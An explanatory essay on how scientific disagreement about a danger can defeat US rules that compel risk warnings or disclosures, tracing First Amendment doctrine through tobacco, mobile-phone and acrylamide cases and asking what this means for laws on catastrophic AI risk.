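# How scientific disagreement about AI risk can block regulation that depends on stating that risk

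## When a rule depends on someone stating a risk

Governments control dangerous products partly by ordering companies to do things, such as fit brakes, fence a machine or stop selling a drug. They also use rules that depend on someone stating a risk. A seller prints a warning, a company publishes a report on the harm it might do, or an agency declares a substance dangerous and regulates it on that basis. When experts dispute the danger, a company that dislikes such a rule can challenge the statement, and if the challenge succeeds, the rule usually fails too.

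The weak point matters most in the United States, where the First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and companies hold both rights. Lawyers call statements that the law forces someone to make "compelled speech." Outside commerce, courts "generally disfavor" it, according to Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026).

Experts disagree openly about whether the most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe. California and New York have passed laws requiring the companies that train these models to publish safety frameworks. Could opponents use the experts' disagreement to block such laws, or a future compulsory warning or safety mandate, as Monsanto and a group of farm associations blocked a cancer warning for weedkiller?

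### Who has to state the risk

With a warning label, the seller states the risk but the government supplies the message. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, works this way. The state keeps a list of chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer or reproductive harm, and a business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it exposes anyone to them. Violations can bring penalties of up to $2,500 a day each, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. A business may write its own warning, but it has little reason to, because using the state's model wording protects it from those suits. As a result, a company may tell its customers something about its own product that it believes is false.

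When a law requires a risk report, the legislature sets the headings and the company chooses the wording. California's SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. A federal appeals court held in November 2026 that this requirement probably violates the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

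Sometimes the government itself has to state the risk. Congress may let an agency use a power only after the agency concludes that something endangers people, as the Clean Air Act does for pollutants from new cars. The company doesn't have to state anything, so it has no free-speech objection to the finding, and its lawyers challenge the agency's evidence instead.

A legislature can often regulate conduct without anyone having to state a risk. A speed limit binds drivers even if the law never describes what a car can do to a pedestrian. Legislators often open a statute with findings about the harm they mean to prevent, but the duty to comply usually doesn't depend on them. If a law truly regulates conduct, a court may ask only whether it is a rational way to address the problem. This standard, called rational-basis review, is very easy to meet. However, the Congressional Research Service's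 *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* notes that speech and conduct can be hard to tell apart, and that the Supreme Court has not often used this doctrine to uphold a law against a free-speech challenge.

### Hazard, risk and consensus

People who argue about a danger are often arguing about two different things, hazard and risk. A hazard is something's capacity to cause harm at some level of exposure. Risk is the likelihood that the harm occurs in real conditions. A toddler can drown in a deep swimming pool, for example, and a locked fence around the pool lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

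Scientific bodies do not all answer the same one of these questions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which belongs to the World Health Organization, sorts chemicals by hazard: could this cause cancer at some dose? Proposition 65 borrows IARC's list, yet it excuses a seller who can prove that no more than one person in 100,000 would get cancer from a lifetime of exposure, and that is a measure of risk. The gap can be wide. IARC classified glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In the case that followed, the Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the judges observed that no agency, IARC included, had found a cancer risk at the exposures people actually meet. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.)

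A scientific consensus is the position that most specialists in a field accept after examining the evidence. It does not require unanimity or a vote. Outsiders infer it from review articles, assessments by scientific academies, and the separate conclusions of regulators in different countries. In the glyphosate case, both sides agreed that there was no consensus that the chemical causes cancer. The judges reached the same conclusion more or less by counting agencies, with IARC on one side and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea on the other.

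Counting agencies is crude, though it is hard to see what else a judge without scientific training could do. The more serious problem is that "no consensus that this is dangerous" can mean either that nearly all experts think the product is safe or that they are evenly divided. A court that asks only whether a consensus supports the warning will treat the two situations alike.

### How an American court picks its test

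When a law compels someone to make a statement, courts start from strict scrutiny, the harshest test, because forcing a person to deliver a particular message changes the content of their speech. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive this test. Laws that regulate the content of speech without compelling a message can also trigger it. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, decided on October 29, 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that stops employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about the employer's political or religious views. The law regulated content because it applied only when an employer raised those topics, and it remains blocked while the case continues.

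The government can first try to avoid strict scrutiny by showing that the speech is commercial. Speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, is the core of that category. Judges also consider whether a statement promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive, but they disagree about how much speech beyond sales proposals counts as commercial. If the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny still applies.

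The standard test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York utility regulator's ban on promotional advertising by an electric utility. Under the Central Hudson test, also called intermediate scrutiny, the government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

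The second way out leads to the most lenient test, named after the 1985 case Zauderer. If the compelled statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial", the government need only show that the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit treats this test as an exception to Central Hudson, so a warning that doesn't qualify must pass that stricter test. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe other courts that treat Zauderer as the ordinary rule for compelled commercial statements and reserve Central Hudson for restrictions on speech. They also describe a minority of judges who would limit Zauderer to its original purpose of correcting misleading advertisements.

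### What "uncontroversial" meant in 1985, and after 2018

The Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) arose from a small dispute over a lawyer's newspaper advertisement. In the spring of 1982, Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. It brought him 106 clients, but it also led to a disciplinary complaint. Ohio objected, among other things, that he had not mentioned court costs, which a losing client might still have to pay and which most readers would not distinguish from fees.

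The Court threw out the parts of Ohio's reprimand that concerned the drawing of the device and the legal advice in the advertisement, but upheld the part about costs. The justices reasoned that the cost requirement made Zauderer say somewhat more than he wanted to, but did not stop him from telling the public anything. The Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact. As part of this reasoning, the Court remarked that Ohio had required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of the lawyer's services. That famous phrase reads as a description of what Ohio did, in a case where nobody doubted that losing clients can owe costs. The Court did not define "factual" or "uncontroversial", and it still has not expressly done so.

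That mattered less than one might expect for three decades, until the Supreme Court decided *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA) in 2018. The case concerned a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which offer pregnancy services and try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, with a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to post a notice that they had no medical license. The Court held, five to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

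The Court did not apply the lenient test to the licensed notice because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centers' own, and because those services included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic."

The NIFLA decision unsettled people because the notice was true. Stenz (2019), in *The Demise of Zauderer*, argues that other courts had until then asked only whether the compelled information was accurate, and that NIFLA let even an indisputable fact fall outside the Zauderer test. But Fowler, in *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures*, writes that lower courts had disagreed about the word "uncontroversial" since 1985. On either account, after 2018 a company could argue that a true statement was still too controversial to compel.

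How far the argument reaches depends on which of the Court's two reasons a judge stresses. A warning about the seller's own product avoids the objection about other people's services. But a judge who focuses on the word "topic" has to decide which other topics are too contested, and the Ninth Circuit has since included scientific disputes about cancer. In response to the dissent, the NIFLA majority wrote that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. However, it did not list those warnings, and a warning about a newly suspected danger has no long history of being permitted.

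The Court tightened the lenient test when it reviewed the unlicensed notice. It assumed that Zauderer applied but still required California to prove a harm that was "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and found that California had not done so. The alleged harm, patients' confusion about who was treating them, is very different from the harms toxicologists study. But the government bears the burden of proof, so a dispute about whether any harm exists could weaken the legal case even for a warning that qualifies for the lenient test.

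### Why the choice of test usually decides the case

Nearly every challenge to a compelled warning argues that the government could have achieved its aim in some other way and that the rule covers only part of the problem. The Supreme Court rejected both objections in a footnote in Zauderer, saying it would not strike down a disclosure rule merely because someone could imagine an alternative, and that governments may ordinarily address a problem piecemeal.

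In NIFLA, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the licensed notice and accepted both objections. It found the notice "wildly underinclusive" because the requirement did not apply to most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, which also served low-income women. The Court also said California could have run an advertising campaign or posted the information on public property near the centers.

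Once a warning fails to qualify for the lenient Zauderer test, the company can argue against almost any label that the government could spread the message itself. The trial judge in the glyphosate case accepted that argument, pointing to advertising campaigns and the internet, and on appeal the Ninth Circuit called the level of scrutiny "outcome determinative". Laws do sometimes pass the stricter Central Hudson test, and some judges begin with it and uphold the law without deciding whether Zauderer applies. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that most disclosure laws survive once a court picks Zauderer, so a law has a better chance if the court considers its warning "uncontroversial".

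The tests may change again. On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), a drug-industry challenge to an Oregon disclosure law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI has filed a brief in the case. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, takes the request as a sign that the Court is considering hearing the case. The justices make such requests in about a dozen cases a term, out of thousands of petitions.

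### Four routes from disagreement to defeat

Under this doctrine, a company that must print a label or write a report can challenge the requirement on free speech grounds. Scientific disagreement helps its case by taking the required statement out of the Zauderer test. This kind of challenge is mostly unavailable when the law doesn't require the company to say anything.

A state's warning can also fail because a federal agency has looked at the same evidence and concluded the opposite. Valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. In 2019 the EPA announced that it would not approve glyphosate products carrying a Proposition 65 warning, because it considered the warning false and misleading. In such a conflict, the federal government has the advantage however good the state's science is.

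An agency that must find a danger before it can regulate has to back that finding with evidence and reasons, and a court can cancel its decision if the record doesn't support it. Experts who dispute the danger give challengers material for their case. Courts can also cancel a decision that clears a product. In June 2022, for example, a Ninth Circuit panel threw out part of the EPA's 2020 decision clearing glyphosate.

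Scientific disagreement can block a rule politically, without a court. Legislators who hear experts contradict one another can let a bill die, a governor can veto it, and a new administration can start withdrawing its predecessor's finding. No standard of proof applies, so nobody has to show that the danger is unreal, and doubt about whether to act this year can be enough. For a conduct rule, this is often the main threat, because once a legislature passes one, scientific disagreement can usually no longer stop it.

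## Tobacco: manufactured doubt, and warnings that survived once the science was settled

From 1954, American cigarette companies resisted health warnings by telling the public and Congress that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. After 2009 they argued in court that new picture warnings violated their freedom of speech, because by then they could no longer seriously dispute that smoking kills.

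### The campaign after 1953

By the end of 1953, several published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. On January 4, 1954, manufacturers including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds replied in newspapers across the country with an advertisement called "A Frank Statement To Smokers". They promised to protect smokers' health, pay for impartial research and tell the public the results. The advertisement comes first in *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a list of the industry's conduct compiled for a later federal lawsuit.

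The companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to run the research. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, it offered well-paid work to scientists who were willing to question the evidence. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a 1995 study in the medical journal JAMA, used leaked and other internal papers to trace how industry lawyers helped choose which projects to fund and how the industry used the results to influence policy. The lawyers' role suggests that the companies were not simply trying to find out whether smoking kills.

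The best-known description of the strategy is in a 1969 document by the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and was also "the means of establishing a controversy". The author wanted to answer the industry's critics in cigarette advertisements.

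Three years later Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, looked back on nearly twenty years of the same approach in lawsuits, politics and public opinion. SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* quotes him describing it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The companies had no evidence that cigarettes were safe, but they only had to keep the question open. While it stayed open, smokers had a reason to keep smoking and legislators had a reason not to vote for a warning.

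Two books made this history widely known. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the federal workplace safety agency, adapted the 1969 phrase for the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), which describes other industries using similar methods. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, showed that some of the scientists who had helped the tobacco industry went on to dispute the evidence on acid rain and global warming. The historian Robert Proctor told Medical Xpress (*Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, 2007) that later, when sick smokers sued, the companies argued that everyone had always known smoking was bad for them but no one had proof, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

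### What the companies believed

The federal government sued the main manufacturers in September 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed the government's claims for past medical costs but let the case proceed under the federal racketeering law, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. She tried the case without a jury. Before the trial, she imposed $2.75 million in sanctions on Philip Morris because eleven of its senior people had violated her order to preserve documents.

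In August 2006, Judge Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that the companies had falsely denied and minimized the harm of smoking for decades. In her account, the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964, but scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The companies recognized the growing evidence internally, and in the 1950s they began a joint campaign to deny it. She treated the Surgeon General's report of January 1964 as the point at which scientists reached a consensus that smoking causes disease.

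Allan Brandt, a historian who testified for the government, dated the consensus earlier, to the 1950s, but conceded that some prominent researchers were still unconvinced then. The Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link* quotes him as saying, "There was a group of skeptics." On Kessler's dates, the industry spent its first decade exaggerating a real scientific disagreement and only later had to prolong one that scientists had largely settled. She found deception in both periods, since the companies' public denials contradicted what they recognized in private.

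The private record is not entirely consistent. In a confidential memo three weeks after the 1964 report, the president of Philip Morris called it a "propaganda blast", which suggests he had not privately accepted it (SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* describes the memo). Kessler's finding concerns what the companies knew as organizations. The D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

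An earlier appeals ruling had limited the remedies Kessler could impose, but she could still compel speech. She ordered the companies to publish "corrective statements" in newspapers, on television and on their websites about the dangers and addictiveness of smoking, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported.

### What the doubt bought in 1965

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, acted within months of the Surgeon General's report. After hearings in 1964, it concluded that cigarette advertising was deceptive and that advertisers had a duty to warn. It proposed a warning on packs and in advertisements along the lines of "Caution: Cigarette Smoking is Dangerous to Health", followed by a sentence saying that smoking "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases". The Schaffer Library of Drug Policy reproduces the wording.

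The industry won a postponement and turned to Congress. In May 1965 FTC chairman Paul Rand Dixon wrote to Senator Warren Magnuson, asking Congress to leave the agency free to act. The House version of the bill would have permanently barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements. Dixon was willing to accept a three-year pause, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Cigarette Labeling*.

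In July 1965, eighteen months after the Surgeon General's report, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The FTC had wanted the warning to say "is dangerous" and to name cancer and death, but Congress chose "may be hazardous" and named no disease.

Another clause in the act probably mattered more than the weaker wording. It barred anyone from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on cigarette packs, so a state or city that found the evidence convincing could not order a stronger warning. The act also barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's stated purposes were to inform the public and to protect commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" labeling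 rules. Brandt, quoted by Friedman on History.com, calls the 1965 regulations "very weak" and says that getting Congress to override agencies became the industry's overall strategy.

Nobody can say exactly how much of this was due to manufactured doubt. The tobacco companies had so much political power that Congress might have protected them even if it had fully believed the Surgeon General. But doubt gave legislators a respectable reason to write "may be" in the warning. California's governor heard a sincere version of the argument from scientific uncertainty in 2024, when he was considering the AI safety bill SB 1047.

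In 1965, tobacco companies had little choice but to fight warning labels in Congress. The Supreme Court did not give ordinary commercial advertising First Amendment protection until the 1970s, so a court challenge to the labels as compelled speech would have had little chance of success.

The warning on cigarette packs got stronger slowly. In 1969 Congress changed it to "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous To Your Health". Attributing the claim this way is useful when a danger is disputed, because even someone who thinks the Surgeon General is wrong has to agree that he said it. Packs did not have to name lung cancer until 1984, twenty years after the FTC first proposed to mention cancer. The ban on extra state warnings is still in force, although Congress amended it in 2009 to accommodate new federal ones.

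### Pictures on the pack

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco and ordered a new set of warnings. It wrote nine of them, including "Smoking can kill you", and told the FDA to add color pictures. Together the words and pictures had to fill the top half of the front and back of every pack and at least a fifth of every advertisement. The 1984 warnings typically sit on the side of the pack and take up about 5% of its surface. The Fifth Circuit's *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024) tells the history of the lawsuits that followed. (The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.)

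The first case reached the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Several companies sued before the FDA had chosen any pictures, so they were effectively arguing that no picture could convey the dangers accurately. In 2012 the judges rejected that argument and listed acceptable examples, such as a smoker's lungs beside a nonsmoker's. They noted that no one disputed the text of the warnings, and they applied the lenient Zauderer test. They wrote that facts can "provoke an emotional response, spark controversy, and even overwhelm reason" without becoming opinions.

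The Sixth Circuit justified the warnings under that test by relying on the government's interest in preventing deception. As evidence of deception, it pointed to the industry's decades of false advertising and misleading research, citing the 2009 appeal decision in the racketeering case. The industry's campaign to create doubt had become a legal reason to require the warnings.

Later in 2012 the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the specific pictures the FDA had chosen. These included a dead body and a crying woman, and every warning carried the number 1-800-QUIT-NOW. The majority said that the Zauderer test covered only corrections of misleading claims and that these images were mainly meant to shock, so it applied the stricter Central Hudson test. It found not "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would directly reduce smoking, which was the FDA's stated aim. No one disputed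 the dangers of smoking, but the FDA lost because it couldn't prove that the pictures would work. In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit dropped the idea that the Zauderer test applies only to correcting deception.

The FDA did not issue a second rule until March 2020, after the American Academy of Pediatrics and others had sued over the delay. This time it said its aim was "greater public understanding" of the risks, not reducing smoking. It rewrote most of the warnings and increased the number to eleven, with new ones on conditions such as cataracts and type 2 diabetes, and had a medical illustrator draw the pictures.

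A Texas trial judge struck the rule down in 2022 on free-speech grounds, reasoning that viewers could interpret a realistic picture in several ways. The Fifth Circuit reversed in March 2024. It held that customers would read each picture together with its caption, that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial, and that they passed the Zauderer test, which didn't require the judges to resolve the companies' criticisms of the FDA's studies. Tushnet (2024), in *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings in barest nod to consistency*, wrote that she would have thought the result unlikely five years earlier. Since then, the court had used the same lenient test to uphold a Texas law that made social media companies disclose how they moderate posts, and it cited that decision repeatedly in the tobacco case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024.

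The pictures still haven't appeared. In January 2025 the Texas judge postponed the rule on a different ground, that Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA had no power to require eleven. Later that year a Georgia judge threw out the whole rule because the FDA had not disclosed important data from its studies during the public comment period. On August 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas postponement in a second *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The judges reasoned in part that a delay would do little harm because the FDA had said it did not aim to change how people behave. The FDA had adopted that position after the D.C. Circuit rejected its evidence about behavior.

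The Georgia decision is on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) says picture warnings are unlikely for the foreseeable future, even if the FDA eventually wins both cases. Congress ordered picture warnings seventeen years ago, but American cigarettes still carry the text it approved in 1984.

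### The Fifth Circuit's definition of a controversy

The most useful part of the 2024 decision for other products is its attempt to define "purely factual and uncontroversial". The judges treated a statement as factual if evidence could prove it wrong, or if it was a conclusion fairly drawn from the evidence, as opposed to an opinion. They rejected the companies' argument that a statement must be true to be factual, and instead considered truth under "uncontroversial".

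They then defined a factual statement as controversial if "the truth of the statement is not settled or is overwhelmingly disproven", or if "the inherent nature of the subject raises a live, contentious political dispute". A company's dislike of the message is not enough, since every company that objects to a label dislikes it. A connection to politics is not enough either, since the social media companies would otherwise have won their case.

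The cigarette warnings passed easily. The companies did not contest the Surgeon General's 2014 report, which supported the FDA's text, and they agreed that the 1984 warnings were factual and uncontroversial. The judges said the companies had never suggested "any good-faith debate" about whether the new warnings were true.

A warning about a danger that experts still dispute would fail at this step, before the judge considered how strong the evidence is or how bad the harm could be. A statement whose truth "is not settled" is controversial whether the danger is 10% or 90% likely. The government would then have to meet at least the Central Hudson test, which would require the kind of proof about the warning's effects that the FDA lacked in 2012.

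Softening a warning's wording might not help much. The Fifth Circuit also wrote that whether a statement is factual depends on the certainty it expresses. A company could object to "causes" because scientists have not settled the question, and to "may cause" because it sounds like an opinion. The second objection is weaker, since the FDA's approved wording included phrases such as "can cause heart disease". But scientists have established that smoking can cause heart disease, and an agency dealing with a disputed danger may not be able to say even that much.

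The definition also doesn't specify how much dissent makes a fact controversial. Under its plain wording, any serious doubt about the truth might be enough. 600 Camp's *No Big Tobacco*, a commentary on the decision, reads the definition more narrowly, taking "uncontroversial" to mean that there is no good-faith dispute about accuracy. That reading would at least give a judge a reason to disregard skeptics whom a company had hired to create a dispute.

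### Why the tobacco case is easier than an honest dispute

Suppose these rules had applied in 1958, and Congress had ordered cigarette packs to say that smoking causes lung cancer. The statement would have been true, and the companies were privately taking the evidence seriously. But if Kessler was right that scientists had not reached a consensus, a judge would have had to treat the question as unsettled and apply the stricter test.

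By 1965 the Surgeon General's report would have given the government a much better case. The companies could still have brought skeptical scientists to court, perhaps including some they were paying. A judge who wanted to ignore disputes made in bad faith would have needed to see the companies' files, many of which became public only in the 1990s. Narrowing the definition to good-faith disputes therefore helps only when someone can prove the bad faith in time. The worry that courts will reward manufactured disputes came up again in the glyphosate litigation.

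The comparison between tobacco and AI fails here because the tobacco companies privately accepted much of what they disputed in public. Their documents, once public, discredited the doubt and helped justify the warnings. Experts who disagree about catastrophic AI risk do so openly, and nothing suggests that most of them secretly hold the opposite view. A company can cite this existing disagreement, and a leaked memo wouldn't end it. The dispute leaves the truth of a warning unsettled even on the narrower, good-faith reading of the Fifth Circuit's definition, so an AI company could have a stronger objection than the tobacco companies had by the time they got to court.

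## Mobile phones and acrylamide: when a scientific dispute makes a warning "controversial"

Scientists had settled that smoking kills before the cigarette companies challenged the picture warnings in court. The Ninth Circuit later heard two California disputes over products whose harm scientists still disagreed about. One concerned mobile phones and the other acrylamide, a chemical in fried and baked food. In 2019 the court let the city of Berkeley keep a notice about phones, although nobody had proved that phones were dangerous. In 2022 it let a trial judge suspend a cancer warning on food, even though the EPA and IARC had both classified acrylamide as a probable or likely human carcinogen.

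### San Francisco's fact sheet

Phones communicate by radio waves, and the user's body absorbs a little of the energy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates transmitters, has limited this amount since 1996. It had no proof that phones were dangerous, but it wanted a wide margin of safety, so it set the limit about 50 times below the level at which heating from radio waves had harmed laboratory animals.

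In 2010 San Francisco passed an ordinance on phone radiation, and CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued. The city then prepared warning materials for shops, including a fact sheet. In 2011 Judge William Alsup blocked the original materials but allowed a corrected fact sheet, presuming that a government may require some disclosure as a precaution even without proof of harm. The corrected sheet could still mention that the World Health Organization had classified radio-frequency energy as a "possible carcinogen" and advise people on how to reduce their exposure.

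In *CTIA* (2012), a short ruling that does not bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit blocked the corrected sheet too. The judges accepted that its factual statements were accurate but objected to its advice, which customers might take as the city's opinion that phones are dangerous, when the FCC had concluded that phones within its limits are safe. They also relied on San Francisco's statement in the ordinance that scientists were debating the health effects of phones, and on the city's concession that it had no evidence of phones causing cancer. They did not mention the World Health Organization's classification.

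San Francisco said it had copied the advice from the FCC's website. After CTIA sued, the FCC revised its fact sheet and removed a suggestion about which phones to buy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *CTIA*. The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in February 2013, as CTIA's law firm reported in *Precautionary Principle Loses to First Amendment* (2013). The city settled.

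### Berkeley repeats a federal rule

Berkeley tried a more careful approach in 2015. The FCC's tests assumed that people carry phones 10 to 15 millimeters from the body, as many did when belt holsters were common. A phone in a trouser pocket is closer, so its owner might absorb more radiation than the FCC allows. The FCC already required manufacturers to state the necessary distance in their manuals, but a survey the city submitted found that most people didn't know about it.

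Berkeley therefore ordered phone shops to give customers a three-sentence notice. It stated that the federal government sets exposure guidelines for phones "to assure safety", warned that anyone who carries a connected phone in a pocket or bra may exceed those guidelines, and referred customers to the manual for how to use the phone safely. An earlier version also stated that "the potential risk is greater for children". Judge Edward Chen ruled that federal law preempted that sentence, and the city deleted it.

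CTIA sued again and lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2017. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of its NIFLA decision about crisis pregnancy centers. In July 2019 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result by two votes to one (*CTIA*, 2019).

Judge William Fletcher, writing for the majority, went through the notice sentence by sentence and concluded that it was "literally true". The government does set guidelines, a phone in a pocket may exceed them, and the manual does contain instructions. CTIA argued that a series of true sentences can still mislead. Fletcher agreed in principle, but he found the first sentence "largely reassuring" and the second "hardly inflammatory". He also noted that a shop could add its own comments to the notice, and that CTIA had no evidence of how customers understood it or of any lost sales.

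The majority then held that the notice was uncontroversial. CTIA had argued that nobody had proved phones dangerous. Fletcher accepted this on the evidence in the case but called it "beside the point". The FCC had also known it when it set the limits and told manufacturers to explain them. He acknowledged a controversy over whether phones held close to the body can be dangerous, but the notice still qualified for the lenient Zauderer test because it did not force shops to take sides "in a heated political controversy". CTIA had not argued that the scientific disagreement made the notice controversial, so nobody had contested the judges' view on this point.

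Berkeley informed people about an uncertain danger by telling them about a federal limit, which anyone could look up, without claiming that the danger was real. The 1969 cigarette warning similarly attributed its message to the Surgeon General.

Judge Michelle Friedland dissented on the free-speech question. She wrote that the majority had considered the notice's sentences in isolation, whereas an ordinary customer would read the whole notice and conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe. Berkeley had no evidence for that claim and had denied in court that it was making it. The FCC had written that its limits include such a large margin that somebody who exceeds them is not necessarily in any danger. Friedland wrote that the city should stay quiet "until it is prepared to present evidence of a wolf", and cited research suggesting that people pay less attention to warnings in general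 when they see too many about tiny risks.

Friedland seems to have been right about how people read such notices, since cities do not usually hand out leaflets about safe use to reassure people. But her method requires a judge to decide what impression a warning leaves on customers, and neither side had tested that. If courts look only at the impression, a city may be unable to repeat most government safety limits, because most are cautious.

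### The FCC turns against the notice

The Supreme Court declined to hear CTIA's second appeal on December 9, 2019, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *CTIA—The Wireless Association v. City of Berkeley* (2019). That same month, the FCC created a new difficulty for Berkeley by issuing an order reaffirming that the phones it certifies pose no health risk.

In June 2020 the Justice Department filed a statement in the case with a letter from Thomas Johnson, the FCC's general counsel. The Free State Foundation (2020), a think tank that sided with the FCC, quotes him as writing that the notice "inaccurately suggests that cell phones are unsafe" and could "overwarn" consumers. According to Eggerton's *FCC to Berkeley*, the FCC told the court that its website and the phone manuals already informed people well enough.

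On September 17, 2020, Judge Chen, who had earlier refused to suspend the notice, ruled that federal law preempted it, so he did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that even if the notice was literally true, it could still warn people too much. He held that the FCC, which has to balance public health against the growth of the phone network, could reasonably conclude that Berkeley's notice upset that balance.

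Berkeley had won on the free-speech claim because its notice repeated the FCC's rule, but it lost on preemption once the FCC objected to how the city repeated it. The scientific evidence had little to do with either result. A state that relies on a federal agency's statement to keep its own warning uncontroversial gives that agency considerable power to end the warning.

### How acrylamide got onto the list

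Acrylamide forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy food at high temperatures. It is in French fries, bread, breakfast cereal and coffee. California put it on the Proposition 65 list in 1990, when scientists knew it only as an industrial chemical for making plastics and grout. Researchers discovered it in food in 2002.

The state has little choice about what goes on the list. The trial judge in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025; not the 2026 case of the same name about workplace meetings) explained that several things can trigger a listing. The state's own panel of experts may conclude that testing has clearly shown that a chemical causes cancer. A body that the panel considers authoritative may formally identify the chemical as a cause of cancer, or a government agency may require a label that does so. The panel has named five authoritative bodies: IARC, the EPA, the FDA,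 the National Toxicology Program (a federal testing program), and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. At first the state listed only chemicals with evidence from human studies, but a few years later a California appeals court ruled that the law also covered chemicals known to cause cancer only in animals.

Acrylamide qualified because of how the EPA and IARC had classified it. Both relied mainly on experiments in which rats and mice developed tumors. When IARC raised acrylamide's classification to "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 1994, it described the human evidence as "inadequate."

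After the 2002 discovery, California's regulators considered exempting chemicals that form naturally during cooking. They worried that warnings would lead people to avoid foods they need for a balanced diet, and that shoppers who saw warnings everywhere would stop noticing them. They did not adopt a general exemption, but they later exempted coffee.

### Three against three

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued in 2019. In March 2021 Judge Kimberly Mueller suspended the warning while the case continued. She wrote that the warning "elevates one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate", according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *California Chamber of Commerce v. Becerra* (2022). She also objected that customers who had never heard of acrylamide would assume manufacturers add it to the food.

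The state did not appeal, but the Council for Education and Research on Toxics (CERT), a private group that sues companies under Proposition 65, did. It lost in the Ninth Circuit in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022). The judges placed IARC, the EPA and the National Toxicology Program, all of which considered acrylamide a probable or likely cause of cancer, on one side of the dispute. On the other they placed the American Cancer Society, which thought that acrylamide in food was probably not related to most common cancers; the National Cancer Institute, which had found no consistent evidence of a link to any type of cancer; and a scientist who had reviewed 56 studies of people.

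The judges called this "robust disagreement" among "reputable scientific sources" and said the warning was controversial "however controversial is defined". In 2019 the court had not treated a scientific controversy about phones as an obstacle, because the notice took no side in a political controversy. This time, a scientific controversy was enough to exclude a warning from the Zauderer test.

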